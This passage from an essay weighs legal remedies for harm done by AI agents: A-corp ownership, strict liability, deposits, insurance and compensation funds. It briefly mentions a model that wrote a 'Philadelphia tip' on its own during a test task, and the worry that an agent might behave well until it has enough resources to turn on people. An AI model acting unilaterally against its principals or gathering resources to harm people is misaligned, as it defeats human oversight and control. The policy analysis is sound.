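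The claim about thick identity has deeper problems. Competition would remove A-corps that lost money through penalties but reward those that broke the law profitably without anyone noticing. The incentives also work only if an agent has lasting goals and needs the A-corp's assets to pursue them. The model that wrote the Philadelphia tip was carrying out a short test task, and it is hard to see what a court could have threatened to take that would have changed its behaviour. An A-corp might still have given Anthropic a reason to supervise the test better, but ordinary liability would do that too.

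Some critics would object to agents owning anything, because an agent might behave well until it had enough resources to turn on people. Arbel and colleagues reply that agents would seek resources anyway, and that the law can monitor and confiscate assets held in a registered company. That is plausible for agents that want to stay within the law. But holding assets through a company also makes it easier for an agent to accumulate resources, and a seizure after a catastrophe would come too late.

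Other legal scholars want to keep responsibility with people and companies, which requires thin identity at most. Lynn LoPucki has argued for banning businesses run by algorithms because he expects them to be most useful to criminals. Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin treat AI systems as risky agents without intentions, and would judge the people and companies that use them by objective standards of care. Deven Desai and Mark Riedl argue that existing technical and commercial systems already constrain agents considerably.

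### Accountability with less identification

The law could also make operators pay without requiring much more information about who they are. One way is *strict liability*, under which an operator pays for harm its agent causes even if the operator took reasonable care. A victim such as Ana's shop would not have to argue about prompts and logs to show what the operator knew or how the agent reached its decision. The operator can test and restrict its agent, and strict liability would give it a reason to do so.

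Strict liability does not help if the operator cannot pay. The economist Steven Shavell called this the *judgment-proof problem*. An operator with $1,000 whose agent could cause $50,000 of harm can lose only $1,000, so it will take too little care. An operator who has hidden assets abroad can lose even less.

A deposit solves part of this. Suppose a shop admitted only agents whose operators had each left $2,000 with an independent fund, and the fund paid the shop from that deposit whenever it upheld the shop's complaint. The shop would have to notice the harm, connect it with a deposit and win its claim. If those probabilities were 0.5, 1 and 0.9, the fund would pay in 45% of cases, and the expected penalty for a $2,000 fraud would be $900. The swindler abroad, whose expected penalty was $6 with perfect identification and no deposit, would also face the $900 penalty, and the shop would not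 need to know his name.

The deposit would have to exceed what an agent could take before the fund upheld the first complaint. An agent that committed 100 frauds of $200 each in that time would take $20,000, ten times the deposit. But larger deposits would exclude students and small companies. Somebody would also have to judge the complaints fairly, since a dishonest shop could invent them to collect the money. And a shop that insisted on deposits would lose sales to one that did not.

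*Compulsory insurance* would require less money in advance. An insurer would pay the victim and charge careless operators more. To reduce catastrophic risks from AI, the law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed combining strict liability, insurance requirements, and punitive damages for risks too large to insure. Insurers would also have a better reason to check their customers than phone companies or certificate authorities do, because an insurer loses its own money if it misjudges a customer.

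But an insurer will want to know whom it is insuring, what the agent does and what happened the last time something went wrong. Insurance therefore moves much of the identification to a private company and may not reduce it. Insurance also works poorly when many policyholders suffer losses at the same time. If thousands of operators use the same model, one newly discovered way to hijack it could produce claims against all of them in the same week.

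Victims can sometimes get compensation when nobody knows who harmed them. In Britain, the Motor Insurers' Bureau, funded by motor insurers, compensates people injured by drivers the police cannot trace. A similar fund for agents could pay Ana's shop even if the order came from an unsigned agent that nobody could find. The fund would not deter that agent's operator, and honest operators would pay for it.
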